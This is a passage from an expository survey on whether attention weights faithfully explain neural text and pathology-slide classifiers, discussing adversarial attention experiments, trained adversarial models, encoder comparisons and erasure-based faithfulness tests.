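A random shuffle isn't designed to preserve the prediction. In their other experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the model's own that leave the output almost unchanged. For each text they looked for k sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that

maximise Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

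subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i

Here α and ŷ are the model's own weights and output, and ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output under the weights α⁽ⁱ⁾. The sum on the left rewards distance from the model's weights, and the sum on the right rewards distance between the alternatives, so the search doesn't return k copies of one solution. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes spread over many possible answers can add up. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it and improved the weights step by step. They reported the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

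For many texts this divergence was close to its maximum of 0.69, meaning the alternative weights fell almost entirely on different words. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one word had a high original weight. In the "waste of time" review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability of "positive" stayed at 0.01.

These results depend partly on how much freedom the search had. With two classes, the classifier reduces a text to a single number. The average IMDB review has 179 words and therefore 179 weights, which need only sum to 1 and produce roughly the same number as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter are therefore not surprised that the search succeeded, especially since it could choose weights for each text separately.

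Being free to change the weights does not guarantee that very different weights can give the same prediction, though. In the non-contextual version of "a dull film", "dull" must keep between 0.63 and 0.70 of the attention for the output to stay within 0.01 of the original. The search could still move the weight of "film" to "a", but the divergence from the original weights could not exceed about 0.13. If an encoder had spread the negative sentiment over all three positions, almost any weights would give nearly the same output.

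The tolerance also allows larger changes in the classifier's score, θ · c, when the prediction is confident. When a model gives a probability of 0.01, anything from 0 to 0.02 counts as the same prediction, which includes every score below about −3.9 before σ turns it into a probability. The alternative weights can make the evidence far stronger, or somewhat weaker, and still pass. Two predictions can therefore count as the same even when the context vector and the classifier's score have changed.

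### When a few words give the answer

For discharge summaries that the model labelled as diabetes, however, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction greatly, and the search found only alternatives that resembled the original weights. For summaries labelled as not diabetes, it found very different weights.

Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are highly reliable signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability of diabetes drops sharply if those words are missing or get too little attention. There may be no such signs that a patient doesn't have diabetes. If no passage suggests the disease, the model can predict "no" with its attention almost anywhere in the summary.

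The correlation with gradient importance was nevertheless lower for the summaries labelled as diabetes than for the others. The two results are compatible. Irrelevant words can dominate a Kendall correlation, while moving attention away from the few informative words changes the output directly. In this case, the counterfactual test seems the better guide to whether a highlighted word matters.

Jain and Wallace call the diabetes result an exception, but it suggests that, even within a single model, different attention weights can give the same prediction for some texts and not for others. They had proposed the largest achievable divergence as a possible measure of how far to trust the weights for a given text, and the diabetes summaries are a good reason to use it that way.

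### Two objections to replacing the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter first set out their criticisms in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the discussion that followed. In the published reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiments convincing but reject the counterfactual experiments for two reasons.

One objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment is that a model computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with the encoder and the classifier, so each part is adapted to the others. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights with ones that no trained attention mechanism had produced. They found such weights for one text at a time, but never a model that would produce them over a whole dataset. According to a later critique, which Bibal and colleagues quote, the altered model "cannot even be regarded as a trained model", so changing its weights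 is meaningless.

The other reason is that finding a different explanation does not refute the original one. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". A classifier can reach the same total in many ways, but its trained attention mechanism used one of them.

Jain and Wallace had conceded part of both points. They acknowledge that a model's attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They maintain that the model should then highlight all of them, though they allow that some people will be satisfied with an explanation that is sufficient but incomplete.

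The objection about trained parts limits what the experiments can show. No trained mechanism produced the adversarial weights, so the experiments cannot show that the model might have attended to "was". They do show that its classifier would have made the same prediction if it had. This is a fact about the model being tested, since the hidden states and the classifier are its own. Whether it matters depends on what readers are supposed to learn from the heat-map.

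Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked how much variation in the weights is normal, since Jain and Wallace had given no baseline. They proposed four tests and ran them on six of the two-class datasets with the same BiLSTM design. They measured performance by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

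### Does the task need attention?

The first test used a version of each model trained with its attention weights kept uniform, so the context vector was a plain average of the hidden states.

| Dataset | F1 with learned weights | F1 with uniform weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
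| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the two news datasets, learned attention adds less than one percentage point to performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop both datasets from their other tests. They keep SST as a borderline case. The lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's paper came from 20 Newsgroups, so at least one of the most striking results against attention comes from a task where attention barely improves performance.

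However, a model can learn to rely on attention even when the task doesn't need it. The uniform model learned from the start to do without the weights, while the ordinary model learned to use them. On Yelp reviews, Vashishth and colleagues found that a model trained and tested with uniform weights lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, while a model trained normally and given uniform weights only afterwards lost 6.3 points. The normally trained model therefore depended on attention much more than the task required. A heat-map is supposed to explain the finished model, so a small gap in the uniform test is not enough to dismiss that model's weights.

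### Variation without an adversary

To get a baseline, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters, and compared their attention weights with those of the original model.

From one seed to another, the weights on SST varied surprisingly little, but the Diabetes summaries labelled as negative received quite different weights. Since ordinary training produces large differences for those summaries, the very different adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for them look less remarkable.

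This weakens the case that the adversarial weights are abnormal, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain a negative prediction. If an accidental feature of training determines which words a heat-map highlights, readers can learn little from it about the patient's record. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn, in the slides for a talk on their paper, that trained models might be bad for explanation if their attention varies while their predictions stay similar.

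### An adversary trained as a whole model

To meet their own objection about trained parts, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model for each dataset. It had to imitate the predictions of the original model while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a stands for the adversarial model, b for the original and KL for the one-sided difference on which the Jensen-Shannon divergence builds. The number λ sets the trade-off. At λ = 0 the second model only has to copy the predictions, and larger values reward it more for moving its attention elsewhere. Since one set of parameters had to serve for every text, the model could no longer choose a convenient set of weights for each review separately.

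The table shows the models with the highest F1 among those whose attention weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.4 from the original weights.

| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, adversarial model | Mean change in output | Mean divergence of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
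| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |

The changes in output are tiny, and on every dataset except Anaemia, most of the change does not come from altering the attention weights. A second model trained only to copy the original's predictions differed from them by 0.011 on IMDB and 0.032 on SST. Making the attention weights very different as well increased the difference by only 0.003 or 0.004 on these two datasets.

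Larger shifts in attention affected the datasets differently. The IMDB model kept an F1 of 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615. Even at 0.691, where the two models shared almost no attention, it scored 0.888, slightly above the uniform model. On Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, below the uniform model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the change in output against the divergence. If the output changes quickly as the weights move away, the weights are hard to manipulate. Only the summaries of patients with diabetes came close to this pattern, and they were also the exception in Jain and Wallace's results.

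Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore concede that, for most of the data, the curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They add that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerated the effect, because it found weights that were further from the originals and changed the predictions less. They illustrate this with an IMDB review that praises "brilliant and moving performances". Jain and Wallace's search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1.

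Bastings and Filippova take the trained adversary as a sign that attention is not always faithful. This inference needs another premise, because the adversary is a different network with different hidden states. Each model's heat-map might correctly describe that model's own calculation. The heat-maps conflict only if models that make the same predictions must reach them by the same process. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the model assumption and, according to Bibal and colleagues, see Wiegreffe and Pinter's work as depending on it. The assumption is doubtful for networks with thousands of adjustable parameters. Jain and Wallace's cruder method has an advantage here because it keeps the original hidden states and classifier.

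The trained adversary does prove that a model can predict well without informative attention. Researchers have also trained models to produce misleading attention, so a heat-map showing little attention on part of the input is not enough to show that the model ignores that part.

### The weights as a guide for a simpler model

The remaining test checks whether the weights contain useful information about words. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a non-contextual encoder, which sees each word alone, with attention weights that it could not change. They tried uniform weights, weights from the ordinary BiLSTM and weights from an adversarial BiLSTM. For comparison, they also let the non-contextual encoder learn its own weights. The figures are F1 scores.

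| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The word-by-word model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model scored higher with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it also scored higher than the BiLSTM with uniform attention, though by only 0.002 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the weights capture some measure of each word's importance that does not depend on the particular model. On every dataset except Anaemia, the simple model scored much lower with adversarial weights than with the ordinary BiLSTM's, and on SST and IMDB it scored lower than with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute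 the Anaemia exception to the dataset's many positive examples and few informative words, which left the adversarial weights closer to the original ones than on the other datasets.

This is their best evidence that ordinary training does not assign attention arbitrarily, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness. The score measures how well a second model predicts the correct labels, and weights could help with that without describing how the BiLSTM used them. The simple model also has some access to context, because its weights come from a network that had read the entire text. Some of the benefit may come from that context rather than from the importance of individual words.

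The adversarial row also supports the conclusion, which Wiegreffe and Pinter do not stress, that an accurate BiLSTM can concentrate its attention at positions whose words, taken alone, are poor evidence for the label. The adversarial BiLSTM that supplied the IMDB weights had an F1 of 0.905, slightly above the ordinary model, but a word-by-word model with the same weights reached only 0.700. The BiLSTM's hidden states at those positions must therefore be carrying evidence from elsewhere in the text. Training the BiLSTM to move its attention away from the original weights produced this arrangement. There is no sign that ordinary training does so to the same degree, though accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

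In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a later summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) write that alternative weights exist but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and that the value of attention as a faithful explanation depends on the task and dataset. In their original paper, they also accept that adversarial weights should give pause to anyone hoping to find the one true, faithful account of a prediction in a heat-map. They think such alternatives would be no objection under a looser definition of explanation. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, are more optimistic, reporting that the weights still track the most informative hidden states under adversarial training.

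### Tasks with two texts

All four tests involved classifying single texts, a task in which attention may matter little. Vashishth and colleagues compared this with tasks that involve a second text, such as a question, a hypothesis or a translation in progress. The table shows their results after replacing learned weights with uniform ones, either throughout or only after normal training. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where they measure overlap with a reference translation.

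| Task and dataset | Learned weights | Uniform throughout | Uniform after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification, AG News | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| Classification, IMDB | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Inference, SNLI | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Question answering, CNN | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| Translation, Multi30k | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| Translation, News Commentary | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by what determines the weights. In single-text classification, the score of a hidden state depends only on that state and on learned parameters that are the same for every text. They compare attention in this case to a gate, a common network component that scales a signal according to the signal itself. In their view, a gate's weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. With two texts, the weights applied to one text also depend on the other,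 so attention does more than a gate could.

The comparison with a gate doesn't settle whether the weights are faithful. A nearly shut gate keeps a word's hidden state out of the result, and we could learn something from knowing which gates were open. Models with a non-contextual encoder use the same formula, yet their weights agree much better with gradient importance, so the formula can't be the whole problem.

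The large drops on SNLI and CNN are also partly due to the model design, which Vashishth and colleagues took from Jain and Wallace. The classifier receives a weighted sum of hidden states from only one text. The other text affects the output only by influencing the weights, so uniform weights cut it off completely. On SNLI, the model must then classify how a sentence relates to a hypothesis it has no access to, and its score of 33.9% is about what random guessing among three labels would achieve. The drop proves that information passes through the weights, but not that the words with high weights are the right ones.

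Even here, a model may need its attention weights and still give the same prediction with a different set. In one of Jain and Wallace's SNLI examples, the premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop with his bike, and the hypothesis is that a man is running on foot. Adversarial weights changed the output by only 0.002. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in question answering, the adversarial examples simply shift attention to another occurrence of the right word. In one of the artificial stories, John travelled to the garden, Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. Attention to either "garden" gives the answer, although only one is in the sentence about Sandra. The CNN articles were harder to manipulate, at least by shuffling the weights, probably because the model chooses among many answers instead of two labels.

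Attention has a more obvious role in translation, because each output word needs different parts of the source sentence and uniform weights supply the same average for every word. One might therefore expect the weights to be reliable in translation, consistent with the word tables of Bahdanau and colleagues.

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on German-to-English translation with a recurrent model. At each output word they altered the weights in three ways: they shuffled them so that a different source word had the highest weight, made them uniform, or removed the highest weight. At least one of these changes left the output word the same in 68% of cases for function words, such as "the" and "is", and in 21% of cases for content words. These are minimum figures, since other changes to the weights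 might have left the output word the same in more cases.

In one example from Moradi and colleagues, the model translates the German word "verfügbar" as "accessible". It still produces "accessible" when "verfügbar" gets no attention and "alle" ("everyone") gets the most. But the heat-map was a better guide for most content words, 83% of which stayed the same when they kept only the hidden state with the highest weight.

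The difference between the two kinds of words makes sense, because a translation model also uses the English words it has already produced, and these often determine a function word without much help from the German. The same probably applies to the content words that most often stayed the same when the weights were altered, including "course", "thank" and "bit", which are common in set phrases. At the marker that ends the sentence, altered weights gave the same result 94% of the time, and Moradi and colleagues warn against using attention to find out why a translation stopped too early. They conclude that attention alone cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. Their figures also support the narrower claim that a heat-map is a much better guide to the source of "accessible" than to the source of "the".

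Bastings and Filippova agree that results from text classification may not carry over to tasks in which attention is crucial. But they point out that even in translation, another study got better word alignments from saliency methods than from attention. Attention weights are more informative when a task needs attention more, but they still may not be the most informative measure available.

### What non-uniqueness refutes

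Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the existence of alternative weights does not by itself show that the original weights are unfaithful. In the worked example, the products of weight and reading sum to −1.94. Other weights could give the same sum, but the original weights still show how the model arrived at it.

The experiments show that, for many texts, the model would have given the same label with different attention weights. This refutes a stronger claim that people often read into a heat-map, that the model gave the label because it attended to these words and would otherwise have given another. Calling attention "an explanation" does not answer this objection, because the claim is about what would happen under different weights, which Jain and Wallace tested. Sarpong and Commey now state the result in this limited form, that a model's output does not determine a unique set of attention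 weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise concludes that observing one pattern of attention does not prove it necessary.

How much this undermines a particular heat-map depends on why the alternative weights work. Suppose a review calls a film both "awful" and "terrible", and the model puts nearly all its attention on "awful". Moving the weight to "terrible" would leave the label unchanged, but "awful" is still a good reason for the label, so the heat-map is only incomplete. In the "waste of time" review, the attention can move to "was", a word with no bearing on the film's quality, most likely because the hidden state at "was" already contains the negative verdict. If so, the state at "waste" may also contain information from other words, which makes the original heat-map doubtful too. Alternative weights may also work because the prediction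 is very confident, in which case the output can stay almost the same even when the evidence changes considerably.

Shuffling and adversarial search can't distinguish these cases, because both show only that the output stayed the same. Distinguishing them requires looking at the words that receive the new weight, or removing words from the text and running the model again. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does something similar for a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case. The paper repeats the argument that attention need only be one explanation among several. It also checks how the predictions change without the sentences that received the most attention, which can provide evidence about the model that the argument alone can't.

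## How much does the result depend on the encoder?

If the recurrent encoder is why attention could move from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction, attention should be a better guide when the encoder cannot carry information between words. Three studies of text classifiers can be used to test this, because they changed the encoder and kept the attention layer. All three got better results for attention when the encoder mixed in less context, although another study found a recurrent encoder best. It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to attention, because changing the encoder also affects the model's accuracy, how easily its decisions flip and even what the tests measure.

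### Correlations in a model without context

Jain and Wallace repeated their correlation test with a non-contextual encoder. The mean correlation between attention and gradient importance ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM. The table shows most of the datasets, with a separate figure for each predicted class where there are several.

| Dataset | BiLSTM | Non-contextual encoder |
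| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball / hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (three classes) | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 |
| IMDB (negative / positive) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| SST (negative / positive) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Anaemia (acute / chronic) | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Diabetes (no / yes) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

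The correlation rose on every dataset and for every class. The correlation with leave-one-out importance also rose, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace attribute the BiLSTM's lower correlations to the mixing of words in its hidden states.

Part of the rise is a matter of arithmetic, however. The sum behind gradient importance, Σₜ αₜ (θ · ∂hₜ/∂xₛ), has a term for every hidden state that the word at position s can affect. In a BiLSTM that may be all of them, but with a non-contextual encoder only one term remains:

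αₛ (θ · ∂hₛ/∂xₛ)

The word's attention weight is now a factor in the score that the test compares it with, so even weights that had nothing to do with the text would correlate with that score. If the logarithms of the two factors were independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the Kendall correlation would be exactly 0.5. The figures for CNN and SNLI are close to 0.5, though most of the others are well above it. Leave-one-out importance also depends directly on the attention weight, because removing a word from a non-contextual model changes the classifier's score by an amount proportional to αₛ / (1 − αₛ).

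The comparison is still useful, because people who read a heat-map assume that a word's weight scales its effect on the prediction, and in a non-contextual model it does. But the high correlations can't show that training has put the large weights on the right words. A shared factor also weakens Jain and Wallace's argument that noise from irrelevant words should have lowered these correlations too. It would tend to put even the irrelevant words in a similar order, so the noise could be present in both models but lower the correlation in only one.

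The non-contextual models were much worse than the BiLSTMs at question answering. The biggest rise in correlation, from 0.17 to 0.84, was on the second bAbI task, where even the BiLSTM answered only 48% of the questions correctly, so the highest correlation in the table comes from a model that does its task badly. The classification results are more useful because the two kinds of model were about equally accurate there, and the correlations still rose by 0.2 to 0.6.

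### Decisions that flip sooner

Serrano and Smith ran their ranking test on models with recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders and no encoder. In their convolutional encoder, each hidden state depends on at most two neighbours on either side. They suspected that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across many positions. If so, decisions should flip sooner with the other two designs.

The results fit this. In the models that apply attention directly to words, decisions flipped much sooner with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and sooner still with no encoder. In the hierarchical models, which apply attention to sentences, the difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller. Serrano and Smith attribute this to the texts having few sentences, since two neighbouring sentences on either side can cover much of a short review.

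An early flip doesn't prove that the attention ranking is good, though. In the models without an encoder, removing hidden states in random order usually flipped decisions sooner too, which suggests that these decisions were less stable. This was most extreme for Amazon reviews. With attention over words and no encoder, at most 12.4% of the test reviews needed more than half of their words removed before the decision flipped, under any of the four rankings, including random order. Serrano and Smith explain that without an encoder the context vector is a weighted average of word embeddings, so the embeddings themselves have to encode the decision. This is hardest on the Amazon dataset, which has more than twice as many documents per distinct word as any of the others.

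The models also differ in accuracy. These are the percentages for the models that apply attention to words:

| Dataset | Recurrent | Convolutional | No encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo Answers | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDB | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Yelp | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

On every dataset, accuracy falls as context decreases, and it falls most on Amazon, where random removal worked especially well. A less accurate model is probably also less confident, and a decision with a small margin takes fewer removals to overturn.

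A smaller complication is that the averages for different encoders may not cover quite the same texts. If a model's decision stayed the same after they removed all but one hidden state, Serrano and Smith replaced the context vector with zeros, and they left out any text whose label still didn't change. The model had already assigned these texts to the class it predicts from a vector of zeros, and that class may differ between models.

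Comparing two rankings on the same model avoids these problems, because both are tested on the same decision. The encoder still seems to matter in this comparison. Without an encoder, the gradient ranking lost its usual lead over attention, which generally did about as well or better, although the product of the two was often better still. This gives firmer evidence than the early flips did that attention itself becomes more informative when the encoder adds no context.

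### Five encoders on the same datasets

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, by Chrysostomou and Aletras, has the widest comparison. It mainly tests a method for making attention more faithful by adding information about individual words to the model, but it also reports results for unmodified models. These use five encoders: a non-contextual MLP, a convolutional network (CNN), a bidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional GRU, and BERT with an attention layer on top. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained each on five two-class datasets (SST, IMDB, AG News, tweets about drug side effects, and the anaemia summaries), with both additive and dot-product attention.

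They removed words from the input, whereas Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero, so in a recurrent model a large weight on a word that affects the prediction should now count as faithful.

The table gives the average share of words that had to be removed before the decision changed. The gradient is taken with respect to the attention weight, as in Serrano and Smith. Word omission is a signed form of leave-one-out importance, based on the probability of the predicted class. For word omission and Integrated Gradients, each figure is the average of the ten results that Chrysostomou and Aletras report for that encoder.

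| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Attention × gradient | Word omission | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GRU | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

In the attention column, the order of the encoders roughly follows how much context they mix in. Attention still does poorly in the recurrent models when actual words are deleted, as they lose more than half the text before the decision changes. Removing only the word with the highest weight gives a similar order, except that the CNN comes ahead of the MLP although it mixes in more context. This removal changed 9.3% of decisions with the CNN, 8.0% with the MLP, 6.2% with either recurrent encoder and 4.8% with BERT. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest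 that attention becomes more important to a model when its encoder contextualises less.

The type of attention and the dataset also affect these figures. Averaged over all five encoders, the attention ranking needed 44% of the words with additive attention and 60% with dot-product attention. This 16-percentage-point gap is as large as the one between the MLP and the GRU. The dataset matters far more, with averages from 28% on the anaemia summaries to 88% on the tweets.

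### Better attention or weaker decisions?

The MLP needs the fewest removals in every column of the table, not just the attention column. Its decisions are easier to flip, so it would probably still need the fewest removals even if attention were equally good at finding the important words with all five encoders.

One way to allow for this is to compare attention with the best of the other rankings for the same encoder. The attention ranking removes an extra 24% of the words with the MLP, 19% with the CNN, 23% with the LSTM, 26% with the GRU and 15% with BERT. By this measure, attention has no clear advantage in the models with less context. Compared with word omission alone, however, attention removes only 2% to 5% more of the words with the CNN and the MLP, but 14% to 16% more with the other three.

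I would not put much weight on word omission as the standard of comparison for the MLP. Ranking words by omission takes more than twice as many removals there as ranking them by the product of attention and gradient, even though the two scores measure nearly the same thing in a non-contextual model. Comparing attention with the best ranking is also imperfect, because none of these rankings necessarily comes close to the smallest set of words whose removal would flip a decision. BERT's figure of 0.44 may be well above that minimum, in which case attention trails the minimum by more than 15%.

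The two removal studies also give different results for models without context. Serrano and Smith found attention about as good as the gradient in these models, while in the table the attention ranking needs almost twice as many removals (0.41 against 0.21). The method of removal can't be the cause, because deleting a word and zeroing its weight have the same effect when the encoder treats each word alone. The number of classes might explain the difference. Serrano and Smith's tasks have five or ten classes, while the tasks in the table have two. With two classes, any word that counts against the predicted class counts in favour of the only alternative, so it may matter more that attention weights don't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

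Differences in accuracy are less of a problem in this study, at least among the four smaller encoders. They use the same word embeddings, produce hidden states of the same size and mostly score within 0.02 of one another in F1. The main exception is the tweets with additive attention, where the MLP scores 0.68, the CNN 0.69 and the recurrent encoders 0.73.

BERT is much harder to compare with the rest. It is pretrained, it has many more layers, and it scores about 0.9 on SST, while the others score about 0.76. On the anaemia summaries it does worse than the others, because it accepts at most 512 word pieces and the average summary has 2,180 words. Chrysostomou and Aletras gave it the first and last 256 pieces, which is less than a quarter of a typical summary. Its last place in the attention column may reflect heavy contextualisation, but any of these differences could also contribute.

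None of the three studies meets all the conditions for a fair comparison of encoders. Such a comparison would use models that are equally accurate and equally confident, and would test them on the same untruncated texts. It would delete words rather than hidden states, because hidden states from different encoders don't contain the same things. For each model, it would report where the order given by attention falls between a random order and the best order a search can find. The search could be exhaustive on short texts, since a twelve-word sentence has only 4,095 sets of words to try. The comparison would also change the amount of context in small steps, for instance by widening the window of a convolutional encoder, because going from an MLP to BERT changes much more than the context.

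### Attention over patches of an image

Classifiers of pathology slides look like a good place to find a cleaner experiment. A scanned slide of tissue is too large for a network to process whole, so researchers cut it into thousands of small patches, and usually only the slide as a whole has a label. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed combining such patches with attention, and suggested that the weights give insight into how much each patch contributes to the label. An encoder turns every patch into a vector, and the rest works as it does for text. A common version computes the score of patch i with a gate:

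eᵢ = wᵀ(tanh(Vzᵢ) ⊙ σ(Uzᵢ))

Here zᵢ is the patch's vector, and the model learns w, V and U.

The encoder is normally a large pretrained network whose parameters stay frozen, so researchers can swap it without changing the rest of the design. Several recent studies do this, but most examine where the attention falls, not whether the prediction depends on it. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* is the most controlled of these. In it, Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues (2026) gave identical patches to six frozen encoders and trained the same gated attention layer on top of each to predict genetic alterations in glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Five of the encoders had been pretrained on pathology images and the sixth, ResNet50, on ordinary photographs.

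They then applied the models to 18 tissue samples in which gene activity had been measured spot by spot. For 87 patterns of gene activity, they compared the 10% of spots that received the most attention with the 10% that received the least. For patterns involving whole biological pathways, the average difference was 0.363 standard deviations with the pathology encoders and 0.161 with ResNet50. Changing the encoder could also reverse the direction of the difference. For example, tissue with neuronal gene activity received more attention when the encoder was GigaPath and less when it was H-Optimus-1. Across all the patterns, though, the choice of encoder accounted for at most 1.6% of the variance, and differences between the tissue samples accounted for much more.

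ResNet50 also gave the least accurate models. Its mean cross-validation score was 0.565, where 0.5 is chance, while the other encoders had means between 0.631 and 0.680. The weaker match between its attention and biology may therefore be due to the models' lower accuracy. Even a close match wouldn't show that attention is faithful, because a model may attend to biologically distinctive tissue without basing its prediction on it.

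The smoothness of a heat-map is no better as a test. ResNet50 produced the smoothest maps in Srikanthan and colleagues' experiment, with a spatial correlation of 0.595 against an average of 0.464 for the pathology encoders. But in *Fluoroformer* (2024), on slides with the standard stain, maps from ResNet features were much less smooth than maps from UNI, a pathology encoder (0.054 against 0.353). Smoothness evidently depends on the task and the rest of the model as well as on the encoder.

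Different encoders can also produce different heat-maps while performing similarly. *Going Beyond H&E and Oncology* (2024) reports this for slides from patients with autoimmune disease, where the model built on GigaPath assigned less attention to clusters of inflammatory cells. As with the adversarial models of Wiegreffe and Pinter, each map could still be faithful to its own model. *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025) also compares encoders, using the share of tumour and normal tissue that receives attention, but this does not establish whether the maps are faithful.

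*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares six explanation methods on ten datasets, using two frozen encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, and three ways of combining the patches. For each slide, the researchers removed patches in steps of 1%, once from the highest-scoring patch down and once from the lowest up, and recorded the prediction after every step. A faithful ranking should make the prediction fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they measured faithfulness by the area between the two curves. They argue that because these models accept any number of patches, removing some doesn't create the unnatural inputs that are a problem for erasure tests on text.

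Attention did badly with both encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2. Three other methods were consistently more faithful, and in many cases attention was hardly better than a random ranking. The order of the methods was similar for the two encoders and depended much more on the task type and on how the model combined the patches. This suggests that the choice between two good pathology encoders matters little, but it leaves open how attention fares with very different ones. The results also rank attention against other methods for the same model, so they don't show whether attention was more faithful with one encoder than with the other.

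More fundamentally, swapping these encoders can't reproduce the comparison between an MLP and a BiLSTM because each processes one patch at a time, without information from the rest of the slide. In the terms used for text, they are all non-contextual. Context enters only if another component processes the patches together before the final weighted sum.

Two of the three designs in Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues' study have such a component. One is a transformer. The other, MambaMIL, passes the patch vectors through a sequence model called Mamba and then applies attention pooling, so it is the closest of the three to a BiLSTM with attention. The third design pools the patch vectors directly. Attention was usually much less faithful than the best methods there too, which suggests that contextualisation isn't the main problem. In one model of this third design, which predicts a score for defects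 in DNA repair, many attention maps were no more faithful than random ones.

The most faithful method for that design, on average, was to run the model on one patch at a time and use the output as the patch's score. The attention weight of a single patch is always 1, so the score depends only on the classifier's reading of that patch. In the "a dull film" example, this is the column of readings without the weights. The attention map for the DNA-repair model highlighted much the same tissue as the better methods but couldn't show which areas raised the predicted score and which lowered it. The area between the two curves penalises this heavily, because a signed method can remove the opposing evidence first and push the prediction up. Attention was more competitive in classification than in the other tasks.

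Redundant evidence also causes problems, even without any mixing of context. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) looked for small sets of patches that were sufficient on their own to preserve a model's prediction on breast tissue slides, meaning that the predicted class stayed the same and its probability fell by no more than 0.05. They found that 73% of the slides had at least two sufficient sets of eight patches with no patch in common. Across nine datasets and nine ways of combining patches, removing the patches with the most attention lowered the F1 score by only 0.033, while keeping only those patches lowered it by 0.078. Li and Su did not compare encoders, but similar redundancy in a long review could also delay a flip in the prediction, whatever the encoder.

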